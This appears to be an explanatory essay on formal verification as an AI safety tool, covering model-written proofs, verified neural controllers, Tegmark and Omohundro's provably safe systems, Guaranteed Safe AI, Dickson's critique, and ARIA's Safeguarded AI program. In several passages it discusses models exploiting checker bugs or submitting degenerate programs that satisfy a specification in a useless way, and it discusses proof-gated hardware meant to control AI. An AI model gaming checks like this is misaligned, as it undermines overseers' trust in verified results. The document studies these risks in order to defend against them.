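The division of labor is the same as in proof-carrying code. The model proposes a program and a proof. A checker either accepts the proof or reports where it fails, and the model tries again. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. If only one attempt in 100 is valid, the user needs about 100 attempts on average, which takes more computing time but doesn't weaken the accepted proof.

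The universal claim is now that this particular program doesn't crash on any input. Nobody has to prove that the model writes a crash-free program for every request, which is probably false. The proof would be equally valid if the model had produced it by luck.

If a computer runs only programs whose proofs the checker has accepted, then no program that violates the specification ever runs on it, whichever model wrote the program and whatever that model's goal was. This is a universal negative claim about a system that contains a language model, but its proof uses no facts about the model's weights.

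The halting problem is also less of an obstacle here than for a checker that receives finished programs. Any sound checker has to reject some safe programs, but a model that writes both the program and the proof can choose a program that is easy to prove safe. Pérez-Acle's missed programs search forever for a certificate about themselves, which practical software such as an image decoder doesn't need to do.

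Repeated attempts make up for an unreliable model, but they also give it more chances to find a flaw in the checker, such as the bugs in Lean's kernel, or a program that satisfies the specification in a way nobody wanted. The correctness of the checker and the specification therefore matters much more than it would if a trusted colleague had written the proof.

### Programs that contain a network

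The libraries and Signal's code are ordinary software. If a program calls a neural network while it runs, somebody has to connect a proof about the network to a proof about the rest of the program. Komendantskaya breaks this into three statements. Let f be the network, e the code that turns real quantities into the network's inputs, u the code that turns its outputs back into real quantities, and s the surrounding program.

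- The network f has some property Ξ.
- For any network g with property Ξ, the combination of e, g and u has a property Φ.
- For any component h with property Φ, the program s has the desired property Ψ when it uses h.

Suppose a car is approaching another one, and braking at 5 meters per second squared is enough to avoid a collision. The network works with numbers scaled to between −1 and 1, and an output of −1 means braking at 10. The first statement, which a network verifier proves, is that the output is at most −0.5 in every relevant situation. The second converts this into real units, so the car brakes at 5 or more. The third is a theorem about motion, that any controller that brakes this hard avoids the collision.

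The second statement is easy to overlook. If an engineer changed the scale so that −1 meant braking at 8, the verifier's result would still be true, but the car would be guaranteed to brake at only 4. The second and third statements hold for any network or component with the required property, so only the first needs a new proof after retraining.

The tools for these steps were built separately. Network verifiers can't analyze the motion of a car, and general proof assistants are bad at handling thousands of ReLU units. Komendantskaya describes a language called Vehicle, in which an engineer writes the network's specification once. Vehicle then translates it for the verifier Marabou and for Agda, a language for writing programs and proofs. It can also turn the specification into a training penalty, which makes the finished network more likely to satisfy the specification. In 2025, Vehicle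 supported no other proof tools, and Agda is not designed for the differential equations that describe a moving car.

### A proof for each decision

Another option, which Hasan recommends, is to require a proof with every decision instead of proving anything about the network in advance. In a self-driving car, for example, the program that receives a planned path would accept it only with a valid proof that the path complies with the policy.

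Such a claim is often much easier to establish than one about all inputs, because it concerns a single case. If the policy is a formula about distances and speeds, the recipient can evaluate it and needs no proof. A proof helps when the recipient can't repeat the calculation, either because it takes too long or because it uses data the other side keeps secret. Hasan's example is a group of vehicles from different manufacturers that share what their sensors detect and attach short cryptographic proofs that their data meet agreed constraints.

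Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves a specific language model produced a specific reply. A customer could use it to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The provider first publishes a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), the proof takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as producing them without.

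The researchers tested FlashProve on a model with 400 billion parameters, which is far larger than the small transformers that pick the largest number. Proof at this scale is possible because a single reply is one finite calculation. But the proof shows only where the reply came from, so a false or dangerous reply gets an equally valid proof.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something users need. Suppose the only requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement. A model that searches for any program with an acceptable proof may well submit this one, since it is the easiest to prove correct.

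If models also write the specifications, nobody may notice flaws in them. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter article from March 2026, examines a project whose author had an AI system write its formal specifications. One rule defines a file as importable if the policy allows unsigned files or the file is signed. The specification then asserts that a file is not importable if it is unsigned and the policy doesn't allow unsigned files. This follows from the definition alone, so it would be true whatever the software did. The specification also lacked a line it needed to run, so the project's author can't have tried it.

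The article reports that almost every AI-written specification its author had seen covered the obvious properties but missed subtle ones, such as those involving failures that appear only when several processes interact. Even with explicit instructions, Claude could not write a good liveness property for one client. Experts got better results, but that is little help to people who use a model because they lack the expertise. The author also warned that these findings might be out of date within months.

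Newer models are better at working out what a program is supposed to do, though still far from perfect. According to a summary by ScienceToStartup, an evaluation of Claude Code on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, found high success rates both at writing specifications and at the whole task of producing verified programs. Real projects are harder because nobody has a correct specification to compare with the model's version.

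Help Net Security reports that, in Anthropic's bug-finding project, researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of existing programs with 21 known bugs, each of which violated a rule the program was meant to follow. In one method, the model wrote informal proofs that the code was correct. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule and eight when the model had to infer it from the code. Ordinary code review by the model found 20 bugs with the rule supplied and 11 without it.

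The gap probably overstates the difficulty of writing specifications, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke, which also showed where to look. It still suggests that knowing what to prove was a bigger obstacle than reasoning about the code. The models are improving quickly. In code review without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models had memorized bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognized when asked.

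People who write verified software for a living are wary too. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and Antithesis's own tests then found more flaws in the verified code.

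### Ways to get better specifications

Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof, so people are much better off even if they have to write the specification themselves. The Signal project supports this, since its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one line in 250. But 26,000 lines would fill about 500 pages, and an error in any of them could matter. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that, on a smaller project, writing the trusted statements was harder than producing the proofs, which Claude did with little help. Its staff displayed each formal statement beside its English version, which made the review much easier.

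Engineers can also use specifications that fit almost any program, such as "does not crash." Claude could apply this one to 123 libraries partly because it requires no understanding of what, for example, an image decoder is for. The requirement is modest, but it rules out the kind of memory error that many serious attacks begin with.

Specifications can be tested as well. The DeepMind researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, their system proved that the altered code was insecure, so the specification did exclude those bugs. The import rule would have failed a test like this, because its assertion stays true whatever anyone does to the software. Two bugs are a small sample, but engineers could try thousands. Testing seems the most promising of the three replies, since it can expose an empty specification without relying on a reviewer to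 notice. It can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. As Metz observes in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once an application is in use.

### Outputs without a specification

Much of what language models produce is not software. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, the quality of the advice depends on that person's life and on events that haven't happened yet, so there is no formula for a checker to evaluate. The same is true of requests to comfort a friend or explain a political dispute fairly.

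Some properties of an AI-written text may be provable. A program can check the arithmetic in a financial plan or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document. But a persuasive essay can mislead readers using only true sentences if it leaves out the evidence against its conclusion. To prove that a text doesn't manipulate anyone, we would need an exact definition of manipulation that refers to what readers believe and how they will react.

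A company could use a second learned model as the judge in an output filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose. But the guarantee would then be only as reliable as that model, which nobody has verified.

An AI system might write a program that trains another network. A proof could establish that this program follows the training procedure exactly and never crashes, but it wouldn't establish that the resulting network behaves well. That would again require a proof about a learned system.

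## The proposal to run only AI systems with a safety proof

Some researchers want to make a proof of safety a condition for running any powerful AI system. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only way people can be sure of controlling AI that is more intelligent than they are. They point out that no system, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

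### Hardware that refuses unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three stages. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs that the programs obey a specification. A global standard would require makers of powerful hardware to build chips that run only programs with valid proofs. People would keep control of the specifications and the proof checker, which may need only a few hundred lines of code.

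The proposal applies proof-carrying code on a much larger scale and extends it to physical devices. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design program would not produce anything without a proof that it is safe for humans. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also require proofs, so the attackers would have to get past all three checks.

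Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They think networks are valuable because they are easy to train, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Interpretability tools would extract the algorithm from the network. This extraction step is the least developed part of the plan, and researchers can't yet do it for anything close to a large language model. A strict version of the rule would therefore currently shut down all large language models.

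Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that there is no other path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. By the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find.

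If a single finite machine has a safety property, a proof of that property exists, but it may be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw. If the property concerns an epidemic, the proof may be missing only because the axioms about biology are too weak.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

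- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, one can only verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, as with the ten properties of the aircraft networks.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it were built. The table shows three levels for each part.

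| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
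| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can quantify how much of the system's range of behavior it has not covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 9 is enough if there is a formal proof, because people then only have to understand the checker. One system can mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

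Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that certain actions are impossible, and expect ordinary code to replace neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less. They also accept a bound on the probability of harm, and allow any kind of AI system, even one that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves the system or each of its outputs. They treat their approach as part of a portfolio that also includes testing, but consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems.

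### From a dangerous virus to a provable statement

Both papers discuss machines that make DNA to order. The harm to rule out is that someone orders and receives the DNA of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious way and a modest way to prevent this.

In the ambitious version, an AI system has to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit. If x is the sequence and p the limit, the statement to prove is

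if the machine makes x, the probability that x leads to harm is at most p

The world model has to supply that probability, so it has to predict whether a virus with this DNA would infect people, how it would spread and how ill it would make them. A proof has to take these biological predictions as assumptions.

The modest version is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Suppose L is a list of their sequences. One could then require:

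for every order x, if x matches a sequence in L in all but at most k letters, the machine does not make x

This is mostly a claim about a program that compares texts. There are about 10¹²⁰ DNA sequences of 200 letters, far too many to test, but a proof about the comparison covers all of them. Physical and human facts enter as assumptions when somebody uses this result to conclude that no dangerous virus gets made:

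- The list L and the number k cover the sequences that are actually dangerous.
- The machine's chemistry produces only what the program tells it to.
- Nobody has bypassed the program or tampered with the machine.
- Nobody orders harmless-looking fragments, perhaps from several companies, and joins them together.

Engineers and biologists can gather evidence for each of these, but the proof can't confirm any of them. Both versions must also require that the machine accept useful orders.

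### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson criticized both papers in 2024, arguing mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain errors in the code, but a broken transistor could still have made the landing fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

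Dickson also argues that models of biology and people are much too incomplete. In Dickson's view, precisely predicting how a new virus affects a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a chatbot's reply can end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, and a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

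Even a perfect model would need data on the state of the world at the start. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would take more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so people have to infer them from data and allow for error.

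Another objection is that the buyer of a DNA machine can't easily check that it is the machine described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which a hidden capacitor in a chip slowly charges and then opens a backdoor. Dickson also doubts that AI will fix the modeling problems in time, since experts have already spent millions of hours on them and a human-level AI would only add more experts.

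An older objection is that theories of physics may be revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on current physics would remain relevant after the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The gaps in our knowledge of biology are a much bigger problem for such a proof than the lack of a theory of quantum gravity.

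### Replies to Dickson

One reader complained that Dickson treated different proposals as the same. The reader found the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims reasonable, if uncharitable, but said Dickson never engages with what Dalrymple and colleagues specifically propose. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens does not require simulating a human body.

The complaint is only partly right. Tegmark and Omohundro do ask for designs that are provably safe for humans, and the ambitious version of DNA screening is one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples. Dickson's objection is valid against both. But Dickson overlooks the modest version when concluding that we shouldn't expect provably safe DNA machines. Dickson also presents the advocates as mostly seeking guaranteed failure rates of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept probabilities.

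A more general reply is that a model doesn't have to be precise if it is *conservative*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps more. Suppose a power grid's operator expects demand of 30 gigawatts, give or take 2, and the largest power station supplies 1.5. The operator can then prove that a plan with 33.5 gigawatts of capacity meets any demand in this range even if any one station fails. The operator doesn't need to predict the exact demand at each moment, but the proof holds only if demand stays in the range and no two stations fail together.

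Conservative models require a wide safety margin, and advocates hoped to reduce the cost of that margin. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple writes that Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. Operators keep extra fossil fuel plants ready because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. AI could save money by running the grid with a smaller margin, but proving that this is safe requires a tighter model, and the real grid is more likely to behave in ways that a tighter model doesn't cover.

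The model can also include its own chance of error. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is provably safe for n steps according to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A grid plan that changes every half hour has 17,520 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 98.3%. The formula is easy to apply, but somebody has to estimate ε from past data, and a capable adversary would look for situations where that estimate is wrong. Human behavior is especially hard to assign probabilities to. The paper suggests listing a range of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is safer, but it makes many useful systems impossible to verify.

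A conservative approach also helps with initial conditions, since a proof can cover a whole region of starting states, as proofs about controllers do. This works less well where small differences grow quickly, because the set of possible outcomes soon becomes too large for the proof to rule anything out.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two other arguments that adequate models must be possible. One is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weak because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to be right about every plan the attacker might try. Their better argument is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge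 them. Engineers can also monitor these assumptions while the system runs and switch to a backup if one fails. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so a "guarantee" of this kind is only as strong as the evidence for the model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to test these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act in a critical domain only with a mathematical guarantee. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (ARIA, 2024) proposed early demonstrations in electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. ARIA hoped that success would convince scientists that AI with such guarantees was practical.

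The work covered mathematical tools, specialized machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list names 22 theory projects for the tools, including ones led by Abate and Komendantskaya. Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, ARIA canceled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year was more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the program had meant to develop would probably soon be available anyway. ARIA moved the money into the tools.

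ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on applications to physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. The gatekeeper was meant to be a much safer way to use AI than an open chat interface, and that plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous models openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page states that progress in AI had proved this assumption wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

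Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is putting £22 million into eight projects to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A separate team attacks what the projects produce. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further funding round of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of October 31, 2026.

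In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof about a firewall concerns which messages get through, so it needs no model of the weather or of electricity demand. The proof is therefore much more feasible, but it also establishes much less than a proof that an AI system can run the grid without causing a blackout.

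The program runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict, but its results on physical systems are modest so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA's program page doesn't mention any AI system with a safety certificate that controls a physical process. ARIA attributes the cancellations and the new focus mainly to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that such a system is impossible.

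### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing verified code and finding its proof, and predicted that AI would soon do both. For software, they were largely right, as the proofs about 123 libraries and Signal's code show. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. General-purpose models given only the specification produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

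The modest proposals become much more attractive if proofs take less time and money. Between 2012 and 2017, a US defense research program called HACMS built verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Few organizations could afford this at the time. If a proof takes days instead of years, a company can protect many more systems and redo the proof after each update. Engineers can also check a plan against several world models instead of one, or correct a model and prove the result again.

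Dickson's main objections remain, because Dickson never claimed that finding proofs was the bottleneck. A million lines of valid proof about DNA screening provide no evidence that the list of pathogens is complete, and they can't show that a particular machine matches its blueprint. In the revised plan, Ammann similarly argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions become the main things people have to trust. Part of the program therefore now develops ways for people to examine them.

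AI might still help with the models, for example by proposing new ones, looking for cases where two models disagree or suggesting experiments to decide between them. This could reduce the cost of biological research, but somebody would still have to do the experiments. Unlike a proof, a model of a disease doesn't come with a short program that can confirm it is correct.

Making proofs easy to produce also doesn't ensure that developers will use them. The claim that no unproven system is running anywhere is itself a universal negative, and a single data center that ignores the rule would make it false. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that stop working unless they receive a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could cut off. This would control only chips built this way, so governments would also have to deal with the chips people already own.
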